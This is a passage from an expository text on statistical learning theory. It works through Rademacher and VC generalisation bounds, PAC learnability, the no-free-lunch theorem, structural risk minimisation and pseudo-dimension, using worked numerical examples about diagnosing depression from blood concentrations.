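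To get back to the growth function we need Massart's lemma. It states that if a class produces N labellings of the sample, its Rademacher complexity there is at most √(2 ln N/m). Let M be the largest of the N signed sums, before dividing by m. For any t > 0, exp(t · E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)], because the exponential function is convex. That is at most the sum of the corresponding expectations for the N labellings separately, and each of those is at most exp(t²m/2). Taking logarithms gives

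E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tm/2.

Setting t = √(2 ln N/m) minimizes the right-hand side, which becomes √(2m ln N). Dividing by m completes the proof. For cut-offs on three patients, the lemma gives a bound of 0.96, while the true value is 0.67.

Since N is at most Π(m), the expected worst gap is at most √(2 ln Π(m)/m), the form that Sutherland (2023), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, derives for 0/1 loss. If Π(m) = 2^m this is about 1.18, which is vacuous. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, we also need to know that the worst gap rarely strays far above its average. Changing one example moves it by at most 1/m, and an inequality of McDiarmid's for quantities of this kind adds one more term. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

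risk ≤ training error + √( 2 ln Π(m)/m ) + √( ln(1/δ)/2m ).

For rays with 10,000 examples, the two added terms are 0.043 and 0.012, for a total of 0.055. The other two inequalities limit deviations in both directions. To do the same here, we replace δ with δ/2, which raises the total to 0.057. The table compares the three margins for rays at δ = 0.05.

| Method | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
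|---|---|---|---|
| Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality | 0.880 | 0.310 | 0.107 |
| Rademacher complexity and Massart's lemma | 0.440 | 0.160 | 0.057 |
| Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.014 |

We could also stop before Massart's lemma and use the Rademacher complexity of the sample we collected, which may be much smaller than the worst case over all samples. But Mohri points out that computing it means finding the rule that best fits random labels, which is computationally hard for many classes.

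Both routes through the growth function leave a logarithm of m in the bound. Chaining removes it by using the fact that labellings that nearly agree have nearly equal error rates. The union bound doesn't use this fact and treats all labellings as unrelated. Chaining approximates each labelling by a coarse one and then by successively finer ones. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, track the constants and get a Rademacher complexity of at most 60√(d/m).

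This is a better rate, but I would not expect anyone to use it for a calculation.

The bound with a constant of 60 beats the one from Massart's lemma and the Sauer-Shelah lemma only when m is more than e^1799 times d. In *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) similarly doubt that a smaller constant would make one of Lugosi's bounds tighter than Vapnik's for data sets of reasonable size.

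### Which classes can be learned?

A class H is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner, given enough examples, almost always finds a rule nearly as good as the best in H. More precisely, for every ε and δ there must be a sample size, the same for all distributions, beyond which the learner's risk is within ε of the best risk in H with probability at least 1 − δ. The agnostic setting allows any distribution, while the realisable setting assumes that some rule in H fits the truth exactly.

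The central theorem of the subject is that a class of 0/1 rules is learnable, in either setting, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Gupta (2026), in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, credits Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth with completing the equivalence in 1989. We already have one direction, because finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence, under which empirical risk minimisation comes within 2ε of the best rule.

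For the other direction, suppose that the VC dimension is infinite, and fix any learner and sample size m. The class shatters some set of 2m points. We make these points equally likely and label each one by a fair coin toss. Whatever the labels, some rule in H fits them perfectly. But the learner sees the labels of at most m points, and on each of the others it has an even chance of being wrong. Its expected risk, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so its expected risk is at least 1/4 on some labelling. Since risk never exceeds 1, the learner's risk on that labelling is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This argument holds for every m and every learner, including those that don't minimise training error.

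When d is finite, the number of examples needed in the agnostic setting is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) attributes the upper limit to Talagrand (1994), who showed that empirical risk minimisation achieves it. An example with d shattered points, each labelled by tossing a slightly biased coin, shows why no learner can do better. The best rule in the class gives each point its likelier label. Detecting a bias of size ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, and the learner has to do this for most of the d points.

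The theorem gives the order of the required sample size but not the constants. Mohri quotes a lower bound of d/(320ε²) from Anthony and Bartlett (1999), which comes to four examples for half-planes with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality guarantees the same accuracy and confidence for empirical risk minimisation with about 426,000 examples.

In the realisable setting the order drops to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, because a single mistake is enough to rule out a candidate. Mathiasen and colleagues settled the cases in between. If the best rule in the class has risk L, their learner's risk exceeds L by at most a constant times

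√( L(d + ln(1/δ))/m ) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m,

which matches the known lower limit up to the constant. The constant in their main theorem is 200 million, so the result describes how the error shrinks and is no help in choosing a sample size.

In the agnostic setting, the sample size can grow like 1/ε² even when the labels contain no noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that follow a function that may lie outside the class. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs, the sample size grows like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. If there is no such K, it can grow like 1/ε².

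### Machine-checked proofs

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. The first results checked in this area were special cases. According to Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues' *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), Bagnall and Stewart proved the finite-class bound in Rocq in 2019, and Affeldt and colleagues added Hoeffding's inequality in 2025. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), Tassarotti and colleagues used Lean to prove that cut-offs on a line are learnable. The hardest technical part was showing that an interval with the required probability exists, which they say textbooks omit or get wrong.

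Researchers have now formalised most of the proofs in this section in Lean. Sonoda and colleagues checked the Rademacher route, including the ghost-sample step, McDiarmid's inequality and Massart's lemma. The Lean library *FormalSLT* contains the Sauer-Shelah lemma and VC-dimension bounds for uniform convergence and empirical risk minimisation. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised a general chaining theorem; people planned the proofs and AI agents wrote out the details. Gupta proved in Lean that learnability is equivalent to finite VC dimension in the realisable setting.

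The formal proofs also make explicit an assumption that textbooks often leave unstated. The ghost-sample argument needs the event "some rule's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2" to have a well-defined probability, which is not guaranteed for an uncountable class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed it. In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026), Gupta shows that for realisable learning it is enough that the event differs from a measurable event only by a set of probability zero. He also constructs a class that meets this condition but fails a stricter one that Krapp and Wirth proposed in 2024. Each rule in the class gives label 1 to at most one real number, so the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

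## Why does a class that can memorise every sample get no useful bound?

Suppose a laboratory measures blood concentrations so finely that no two patients ever get the same value, and the learner may choose any rule, not just a cut-off or an interval. This class shatters every set of distinct concentrations, so Π(m) = 2^m for every m. Some rule in the class fits the patients' diagnoses whatever they are, just as an unfalsifiable theory is compatible with every observation. A perfect fit therefore gives no evidence about how well the rule will diagnose new patients.

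### Putting 2^m into the bounds

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality counts the labellings of 2m points, so its right-hand side becomes

4 · 2^(2m) · exp(−ε²m/8) = 4 exp( m(2 ln 2 − ε²/8) ).

Here 2 ln 2 is about 1.386, while ε²/8 is at most 0.125 because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. The exponent is therefore positive and grows with m. At ε = 1, the bound on the probability is 14 with one example and 1.2 million with ten. If we fix δ and solve for ε instead, the margin is above 3.33 at every sample size.

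In the Rademacher form, m cancels and leaves the earlier gap of √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which more data never shrinks.

The bound exceeds 1 because of Massart's lemma. The Rademacher complexity of a class that shatters the sample is exactly 1, so without the lemma the bound on the gap would be 1, which is still vacuous. No better proof could lower it further, because a gap of 1 can occur. If some function f gives every patient's true label, the class contains a rule with training error 0 and risk 1, which agrees with f on the m concentrations in the sample and disagrees with f everywhere else.

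### The lookup table

No sensible learner would pick that rule, but a very simple learner can do nearly as badly. It stores the sample in a table, repeats the stored label for any input it has seen, and answers 0 for everything else. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this learner Memorize and points out that it is a case of empirical risk minimisation. With a continuous measurement, its training error is always zero. If 10% of patients are depressed, its risk is 10%, the same as for a rule that flags nobody. If all were depressed, its risk would be 100%.

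A learner with zero training error can still predict well, though. The nearest-neighbour method also stores the whole sample, but it gives a new patient the label of the most similar stored patient. *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, shows that the rules this method can produce have infinite VC dimension, because the method reproduces any labels it stores. Suppose the concentrations are spread evenly over a range and the true rule is a cut-off at the median. With 1,000 examples, the lookup table is wrong for about half of new patients, and the nearest-neighbour rule for about one in 2,000. Both get the same vacuous bound, as do large neural networks that can fit random labels, because the bound depends only on which rules were available, not on how the learner chooses among them.

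### No free lunch

Even a cleverer learner can't have a guarantee for the class of all rules, by the same coin-toss argument that showed classes of infinite VC dimension can't be learned. Garivier (2024), in *PAC learning, No-Free-Lunch theorem, uniform convergence, advanced Chernoff*, presents this as the no-free-lunch theorem. For any learner given m examples from a domain of at least 2m points, there is a noiseless problem on which its risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

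The learner can only guess at the points outside its sample, so a larger domain raises its average risk. With 100m equally likely points, a sample of m misses at least 99% of them, and the average risk over all labellings is at least 0.495. A class that shatters sets of every size contains such a problem for every m, so no learner can guarantee much better than coin-flipping. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower bounds; no free lunch*, extends the theorem to learners that make random choices, and Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a version checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

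The hard problem depends on both the learner and the sample size m, so, as Sutherland notes, there need not be a single problem on which a learner keeps failing however large m gets. If the inputs are whole numbers and the labels contain no noise, even the lookup table's risk tends to zero as m grows, because the table eventually covers all but a small share of the probability. The theorem rules out only a single sample size that works for every distribution.

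It also has little bearing on typical problems. The proof gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings of a large domain have no pattern. Sutherland mentions a website's claim that the theorem "calls the whole of science into question", and replies that the world is not uniformly random. I think that reply is right, but it relies on knowledge about the world that is not part of the bound.

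### One parameter is enough

The sine rules, which label x by the sign of sin(ωx), have only ω to adjust, but their bound is as vacuous as the one for the class of all rules. For the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, we can get any labels we want by setting ω/π to 1 plus the sum of 1/x over the points that should get a 0.

To see why this works, take the j-th point, x = 10^(−j), and multiply it by ω. The result is π times a sum of powers of ten, which we can sort into three groups:

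- Later points that should get a 0 contribute 10, 100 and so on. These are even multiples of π, so they don't affect the sine.
- The point itself contributes exactly π if it should get a 0, which reverses the sign of the sine, and nothing otherwise.
- Earlier points and the extra 1 contribute at most 0.111…, so they move the angle by a positive amount of no more than π/9.

The angle therefore lies just above a multiple of 2π if the label should be 1, and just above an odd multiple of π if it should be 0, so the sine has the required sign in both cases.

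The digits of ω/π encode the labels. For the labels 1, 0, 1, ω/π is 101, or 0101 with a leading zero. If we ignore the final 1, which is always there, and read from right to left, we get 0, 1, 0, which are the labels with 0 and 1 exchanged. So ω is a lookup table written as a single number, and a table for 100 patients can take 101 digits. A computer that stores ω in 64 bits has at most 2^64 sine rules and can't shatter more than 64 points. Counting parameters ignores how much information each parameter can hold.

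### Infinite dimension, or too few examples?

A bound can also be vacuous because the VC dimension d is finite but large compared with the sample. In that case, more data helps. The Sauer-Shelah lemma lets us calculate how much more. If d is large enough for the terms in δ to be negligible, the two margins depend only on the ratio r = m/d:

Vapnik-Chervonenkis: √( 8 ln(2er)/r )  Rademacher: √( 2 ln(er)/r ).

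The first falls to 1 when r = 8 ln(2er), which gives m ≈ 43.8d. The second falls to 1 when r = 2 ln(er), at m ≈ 5.4d. Using the exact sum of binomial coefficients instead of the simpler power lowers the second threshold to about 5.0d and barely changes the first.

| Examples per unit of VC dimension, m/d | Vapnik-Chervonenkis margin | Rademacher margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.30 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.81 |
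| 44 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Lampert gives m > d as a condition for a non-trivial bound. The gap term starts to fall once m exceeds d, but it takes about 5d examples to get below 1. For small d, the terms in δ matter too. Half-planes have d = 3, and at δ = 0.05 the same estimates give thresholds of 174 examples in the Vapnik-Chervonenkis form and 33 in the Rademacher form. These thresholds assume zero training error, and any training error raises them.

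If m is at most d/2, no learner has a good guarantee, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to the shattered set. None of the failure in this range is due to slack in the proofs. Beyond d/2, the unavoidable error falls quickly. Sutherland proves that for some noiseless problem the risk still exceeds (d − 1)/(32m) with probability greater than 1/100, but at m = 5.4d this risk level is only about 0.006.

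Noisy labels give a fairer test of uniform convergence. Suppose the inputs are d equally likely points that the class shatters, and a fresh coin toss decides each example's label. Every rule then has a risk of one half. With m = 5.4d examples, the best-fitting rule has a training error of about 0.33, so the gap is about 0.17, while the Rademacher bound only guarantees a gap of at most 1. When a bound is vacuous at a sample size of a few times d, the proof method may therefore be more responsible than the class.

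Even a finite dimension can require more samples than we can collect in practice. Garivier considers inputs of k measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, where the probability of label 1 changes by at most c per unit of distance. This rules out abrupt changes in that probability between nearby inputs, but the no-free-lunch theorem still applies to samples of up to c^k/2 examples. With c = 10 and ten measurements, that is five billion examples.

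### When the distribution is fixed

One shattered sample of each size m is enough to make the growth function 2^m, even if the actual distribution almost never produces such a sample. For a single distribution, the relevant quantity is the expected log₂ of the number of labellings, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis call the entropy. As we saw, it must become negligible relative to m as m grows.

The class of all subsets of the positive integers meets this condition for every distribution, although its growth function is 2^m. If a sample of size m contains K different integers, the class labels it in 2^K ways, because repeated integers must get the same label. The entropy is therefore the expected value of K. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, show in a few lines that this grows more slowly than m. For any J, the sample contains at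 most J different integers up to J, plus at most one for each draw above J. Hence

entropy/m ≤ J/m + P(an integer above J).

We first choose J large enough to make the second term small, and then m large enough to make the first term small.

Suppose the integer j has probability 2^(−j). With 1,000 examples and J = 10, the entropy is at most 11, so the Rademacher form bounds the expected worst gap by 0.12, even though the class has infinite VC dimension. If the distribution is instead uniform over 100,000 integers, a sample of 1,000 contains about 995 different ones, and the same calculation gives 1.17. More data would eventually help here too, but no sample size is large enough for every distribution, because we can always spread the probability over more integers.

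The condition can also fail for a class that looks simple. *The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property* (van Handel, 2010) gives the example of all finite sets under a distribution in which no single point has positive probability, such as a continuous distribution on the line. Every finite set then has probability zero, but the sample is a finite set that contains all the data, so the gap is 1 at every m.

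Even a countable class of rules can fail to get a useful bound. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025) discuss an example in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli* where each data point is an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses and the j-th rule reports the j-th toss. If the correct label is always 1, every rule has a risk of one half. But because there are infinitely many rules, some will report 1 for all m examples and so have a training error of zero. The class produces all 2^m labellings of almost every sample, so the entropy is m.

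For a fixed distribution, learning can succeed even when uniform convergence fails. Kulkarni (1989) reports Benedek and Itai's characterisation of the classes learnable in this setting and shows that it is equivalent to finite metric entropy. A class has finite metric entropy if, for every ε, there is a finite set of rules such that every rule in the class disagrees with at least one of them on at most a fraction ε of the population. The learner can then choose from this finite set, and the finite-class bound applies. The class of finite sets on the line meets this condition with a single rule, "always 0", which disagrees with each finite set with probability zero.

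The speed of learning also depends on whether the distribution is fixed. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) contrasts two results for noiseless problems. If one guarantee must cover all distributions, the best achievable risk either falls like d/m or stays bounded away from zero. If the distribution stays fixed while m grows, the best rate is exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow, depending on the class. The paper credits this second result to Bousquet and colleagues.

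### Structural risk minimisation

The researcher rarely knows the distribution, so the entropy condition is hard to check. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, makes no assumption about the distribution. It divides a large class into a sequence of nested classes H₁, H₂, H₃, …, each with finite VC dimension, and allows a larger margin for rules that appear later in the sequence.

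Before seeing the data, the researcher gives each class Hₙ a positive weight wₙ, such that the weights add up to at most 1. We then apply the Rademacher bound to each class with a failure probability of wₙδ instead of δ. By the union bound, the total probability of failure is at most δ, even with infinitely many classes. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in every Hₙ satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √( 2 ln Πₙ(m)/m ) + √( ln(1/(wₙδ))/2m ),

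where Πₙ is the growth function of Hₙ. The last two terms form a penalty, and the learner picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and penalty.

Suppose Hₙ contains the rules that give label 1 to the readings inside at most n intervals. Its VC dimension is 2n, and the union of all these classes has infinite VC dimension. Take 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and weights wₙ = 2^(−n). With some invented training errors, the comparison might look like this:

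| Intervals allowed | Training error | Penalty | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.144 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.378 | 0.428 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

Empirical risk minimisation over the whole union would choose the last row, where 5,000 intervals are enough to memorise any 10,000 labels, while structural risk minimisation chooses the second row. If a researcher had fixed the number of intervals at two in advance, the penalty would have been 0.096 instead of 0.099, so leaving the number open adds only 0.003 here.

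The guarantee is weaker than PAC learnability in one respect. Sterkenburg explains that the number of examples needed to get close to the best rule depends on where that rule sits in the sequence, which the researcher doesn't know. The researcher can calculate the bound on the chosen rule's risk once the data are in, but can't work out beforehand how many patients to recruit.

This weaker kind of learning is possible exactly when the class is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. The sine rules form such a union. When the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and ω is at most W, each point changes its label at most W/π times as ω rises from 0 to W. The restricted class therefore produces at most about 2mW/π labellings of m points, so its VC dimension is finite and grows only logarithmically with W. Raising W step by step gives the required sequence of classes, and using this sequence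 in effect penalises rules for the number of digits in ω.

The class of all subsets of the positive integers is not a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. If it were a union of classes Hₙ with finite VC dimensions dₙ, we could divide the positive integers into blocks, with dₙ + 1 integers in the n-th block. Each Hₙ would miss at least one labelling of the n-th block. Joining these missed labellings would give a subset of the positive integers that belongs to none of the classes, which is a contradiction.

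The entropy condition and structural risk minimisation apply to different classes. The class of all subsets of the integers satisfies the entropy condition for every distribution, but structural risk minimisation doesn't work for it. Structural risk minimisation does work for the class of finite sets on the line, which fails the entropy condition for continuous distributions, because that class is the union of the classes "at most n points", each with VC dimension n.

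The researcher must fix the sequence and its weights before seeing the data. Otherwise, as Sterkenburg points out, the researcher could find a rule that fits the sample perfectly and put it in a class of its own, where it would receive almost no penalty. The choice of sequence also affects the result, and the theory provides no way to determine which sequence suits a given problem.

*A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) also objects that the penalty uses each class's worst-case VC dimension. A class in the sequence may be far less rich on samples from the actual distribution, but standard structural risk minimisation still applies the full penalty.

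## How does the pseudo-dimension extend this to real-valued rules?

The rules so far have answered yes or no. Suppose the clinic instead wants to predict how depressed a patient will be in six months, measured by the PHQ-9 score divided by 27 so that it lies between 0 and 1. A rule f now turns a blood concentration x into a prediction f(x), the label y is the later score, and the loss is the absolute error |f(x) − y|. Hoeffding's inequality still works for one rule fixed in advance, because every loss lies between 0 and 1. For a class F with infinitely many rules, we again need something finite to count.

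### Why counting outputs fails

The growth function counts strings of labels, but counting strings of real-valued outputs, f(x₁), …, f(xₘ), fails even for the constant rules, each of which predicts the same score c for everyone. Because c can be any number between 0 and 1, the count is infinite even for a single patient (m = 1).

Yet the constants are easy to learn. Rounding each c to the nearest hundredth leaves only 101 rules and changes no loss by more than 0.005, so the training error and the risk each change by at most 0.005. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound for those 101 rules is 0.020, so every constant's training error is within about 0.030 of its risk. The number of output strings is infinite because we count strings separately even when they differ by amounts too small to matter.

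### The threshold class

We can turn real-valued predictions into yes-or-no answers by asking whether they exceed a threshold t. Each rule f in F then gives a 0/1 rule on pairs (x, t), which outputs 1 if f(x) > t and 0 otherwise. These 0/1 rules form the threshold class of F. If we plot x horizontally and t vertically, the threshold rule for f outputs 1 at every point below the graph of f, so some authors call the threshold class the subgraph class.

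*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines the pseudo-dimension of F as the VC dimension of its threshold class. David Pollard used a close variant in 1984, and David Haussler later named it the pseudo-dimension.

For the constants, the threshold rule outputs 1 if c > t. It can give a single pair either label. For two pairs with t₁ ≤ t₂, it can't output 0 on the first and 1 on the second, because a constant above t₂ is also above t₁. So the constants have pseudo-dimension 1, although they produce infinitely many outputs.

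An equivalent definition does not mention the threshold class. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), F pseudo-shatters the inputs x₁, …, xₘ if, for one fixed choice of thresholds r₁, …, rₘ, the rules in F produce all 2^m patterns of "above" and "not above". The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that F pseudo-shatters. No rule can exceed the higher of two thresholds at x without exceeding the lower one, so a shattered set of pairs never contains the same x twice, and the two definitions therefore agree.

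Pseudo-shattering can also be described geometrically. A rule's outputs on m inputs are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space, and the thresholds r₁, …, rₘ give another point, r. The hyperplanes through r perpendicular to the axes divide the space into 2^m orthants, which for m = 2 are the four quadrants around r. F pseudo-shatters the inputs if, for some r, its output points meet every orthant. Equivalently, some shift of the set of output points meets every orthant around the origin. For the constants on two patients, the output points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A diagonal line meets at most three of the four quadrants around any point, so the constants do not pseudo-shatter the two patients.

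The threshold class is an ordinary 0/1 class, so it has a growth function Π(m). If the pseudo-dimension is d, then Π(m) = 2^m up to m = d, and by the Sauer-Shelah lemma Π(m) is at most S(m, d) for every m. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) reduces a question about pseudo-dimension to one about VC dimension in the same way.

Some papers, such as *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026), use the condition f(x) ≥ r instead of f(x) > r. The choice doesn't affect the pseudo-dimension. We can pick one rule for each of the 2^m patterns. At each input, the lowest output of these rules that should count as above the threshold is higher than the highest output that should not, so we can move the threshold halfway between them. Then no output equals its threshold, and both conditions give the same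 answer.

### Some standard classes

For 0/1 rules, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension. If the class shatters a set of inputs, it also pseudo-shatters them, with every threshold set to 1/2. Conversely, if the class pseudo-shatters a set, each threshold must be at least 0 and below 1, since otherwise every rule's output would fall on the same side of it. An output exceeds such a threshold exactly when it is 1, so the class produces every 0/1 labelling of the set and therefore shatters it.

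The other basic result, due to Dudley, is that a class that forms a d-dimensional vector space has pseudo-dimension exactly d. Such a class consists of all weighted sums of d fixed functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

To see that it is at most d, take any d + 1 inputs. The output points lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, so there are weights w₁, …, w_(d+1), not all zero, for which

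w₁f(x₁) + … + w_(d+1)f(x_(d+1)) = 0 for every f in F.

For any thresholds rᵢ, the sum of the terms wᵢ(f(xᵢ) − rᵢ) has the same value for every rule f in F, because Σᵢ wᵢf(xᵢ) = 0. A rule that is above the thresholds where wᵢ is positive and below them where wᵢ is negative makes this sum positive, and a rule with the reverse pattern makes it negative. F can't contain both, so it does not pseudo-shatter the d + 1 inputs.

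To show that the pseudo-dimension is at least d, we pick inputs one at a time. As long as we have fewer than d, some rule in F is zero on all of them but not everywhere, and we add an input where that rule is not zero. Each new input raises the dimension of the set of output points by one. After d steps the output points fill d-dimensional space, so they meet every orthant.

Straight lines, f(x) = ax + b, are weighted sums of the two functions x and 1, so their pseudo-dimension is 2. At the concentrations 1, 2 and 3, a line's middle value is always the average of the other two. Suppose the thresholds are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The constant line f(x) = 0.45 is above the first threshold, below the second and above the third. No line can produce the reverse pattern, because a line that is below 0.4 at 1 and 3 is also below 0.4 at 2.

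| Class | Pseudo-dimension |
|---|---|
| Constants | 1 |
| Straight lines | 2 |
| Polynomials of degree at most k | k + 1 |
| Weighted sums of n measurements, plus a constant | n + 1 |
| Any N rules | at most log₂ N |
| sin(ωx), with ω adjustable | infinite |
| All positive functions | infinite |

A class of N rules has pseudo-dimension at most log₂ N because pseudo-shattering m inputs requires at least 2^m different rules. The functions sin(ωx) have infinite pseudo-dimension, since setting every threshold to zero recovers the sine rules, which shatter sets of every size.

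### Why every input needs its own threshold

Using a single threshold, such as zero, can miss the complexity of a class. Consider the class of all positive functions. Every function in it is above zero everywhere, so thresholding at zero produces a single labelling and a VC dimension of 0. But for any positive scores the patients get, the class contains a function that matches them exactly. With thresholds of 1, it pseudo-shatters every finite set of inputs.

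Using the same threshold for all inputs also fails, even if that threshold can take any value. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the class contains every rule that outputs either 10x or 10x + 1 at each input x. A common threshold can separate the two possible outputs at only one input, so it would give this class a dimension of 1. But the last digits of a rule's outputs can form any string of zeros and ones, and thresholds that vary with the input, set at 10x + 0.5, recover every such string.

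Subtracting 10x from every rule in this example leaves the class of all 0/1 rules. Adding a fixed function g to every rule in a class does not change the pseudo-dimension, because we can add g(xᵢ) to each threshold and keep the same patterns. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) applies this to differences between 0/1 decision rules and a fixed function q. The differences are no longer 0/1 rules, but their pseudo-dimension is still the VC dimension of the original class.

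Strictly increasing transformations of the output don't change the pseudo-dimension either, since they preserve the order of the outputs at each input. For example, the class of weighted sums of n measurements still has pseudo-dimension n + 1 after a logistic curve turns the sums into probabilities. A transformation that never decreases but is flat in places can lower the pseudo-dimension but not raise it. The bounds below require outputs in a fixed range, so we can replace a straight line's values below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1, and the pseudo-dimension of the class of lines will still be at most 2.

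The same reasoning applies to the absolute error when the label y is 0 or 1 and the rule f outputs a probability. The error is f(x) when y = 0 and 1 − f(x) when y = 1. On each example, it either increases or decreases as the prediction increases, so the class of losses has the same pseudo-dimension as F. When y can be any score between 0 and 1, the error falls until the prediction reaches y and then rises, so we need another argument.

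### From thresholds to averages

Risk and training error are averages, while the threshold class only gives yes-or-no answers. The link is a standard identity. If f takes values between 0 and M, then

mean of f = ∫₀^M P(f(x) > t) dt.

For example, suppose f is 0.2 for half the patients and 0.6 for the other half. The probability in the integral is 1 for t up to 0.2, then 1/2 up to 0.6, and 0 after that. The integral is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is the mean of f.

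The same identity holds for a sample average, with shares of the sample in place of probabilities. Call the set of inputs where f(x) > t a level set of f. If, for every level set of every rule, the share of the sample in the set is within ε of the set's probability, then every rule's sample average is within Mε of its mean. Uniform convergence over the level sets therefore implies uniform convergence of the sample averages.

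In regression, however, we average the loss. The error |f(x) − y| exceeds t if f(x) is above y + t or below y − t. If t = 0.1 and two patients have later scores of 0.3 and 0.8, we compare the first patient's prediction with 0.2 and 0.4, and the second's with 0.7 and 0.9. The thresholds depend on y even when t is fixed, so the level sets of f are not enough. The threshold class covers this case because its outputs on the 2m pairs (x, y + t) and (x, y − t) determine which of the m errors exceed t.

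A second difficulty arises even without labels. The class of level sets lets t vary from rule to rule, which can make it far richer than the threshold class. Number the finite sets of whole numbers S₁, S₂, … and let the rule fₙ output 2n + 1 on the members of Sₙ and 2n on every other whole number. Every finite set is a level set of some rule, so the level sets have infinite VC dimension. But the pseudo-dimension is 1. Take two inputs, the first with the lower threshold or an equal one. A rule can be above the second threshold but not the first only if both thresholds lie between its two possible outputs. At most one rule meets this condition, and every other rule is above both thresholds or neither. If that one rule is above only the second threshold, no rule is above only the first, so two inputs never show all four patterns.

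An increasing transformation can map these outputs into the range from 0 to 1 without changing either dimension. A bound based on level sets would then be vacuous, even though the class has the same pseudo-dimension as the class of constant functions.

### Random thresholds and covering numbers

Pollard avoided both difficulties by counting rules only up to a small error, as we did when we rounded the constants. The distance between two rules f and g is the average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the sample. The covering number at distance ε is the smallest number of functions such that every rule in F lies within ε of at least one of them. For example, every constant between 0 and 1 lies within 0.1 of one of the five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the covering number of these constants at distance 0.1 is at most five.

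For 0/1 rules, two different labellings of m examples are at least 1/m apart. No function can be within a distance smaller than 1/(2m) of both, so at that scale the covering number equals the number of labellings. *The Pseudo-Dimension and Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Anthony and Bartlett, 1999) therefore treats covering numbers as a generalisation of the growth function and uses the pseudo-dimension to bound them.

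The bound comes from choosing thresholds at random. Take N rules from F, any two of which are more than ε apart on the sample. Draw k inputs from the sample at random, and give each one a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and M. Two rules f and g answer differently on such a pair if the threshold falls between f(x) and g(x). The chance of this is their distance divided by M, which is more than ε/M. So the chance that they agree on all k pairs is less than

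(1 − ε/M)^k ≤ exp(−kε/M).

If k is (M/ε) ln(2N), rounded up, this chance is below 1/(2N). By the union bound, a given rule then has less than an even chance of sharing its pattern with any of the others. On average, more than N/2 of the rules have a pattern to themselves, so at least one draw of inputs and thresholds gives more than N/2 different patterns. But the threshold class has VC dimension d, so by the Sauer-Shelah lemma it produces at most (ek/d)^d patterns on k pairs. Ignoring the rounding, we get

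N/2 ≤ ( (eM/(εd)) ln(2N) )^d.

The right-hand side grows only with the logarithm of N, so N can't be too large. Haussler's version of the calculation gives

N < 2( (2eM/ε) ln(2eM/ε) )^d.

If we keep adding rules to the collection until we can add no more, every rule in F is within ε of some rule in the collection, so the collection is a cover. The same limit therefore applies to the covering number.

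For M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit on the covering number is about 434 for the constants, although five functions are enough to cover them. The limit is about 94,000 for straight lines cut off at 0 and 1, and about 5 × 10^23 for a class of pseudo-dimension 10. These limits are large, but they don't depend on the number of examples, m, whereas the growth function of the threshold class keeps rising with m.

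### The resulting bound

We can now repeat the ghost-sample proof with one change. Infinitely many rules may have different losses on the 2m real and ghost examples, so we replace each rule with the nearest function in a cover. If a rule and its replacement differ by at most η on average over the 2m examples, the difference between the two samples' errors changes by at most 2η. We then apply the union bound only to the functions in the cover.

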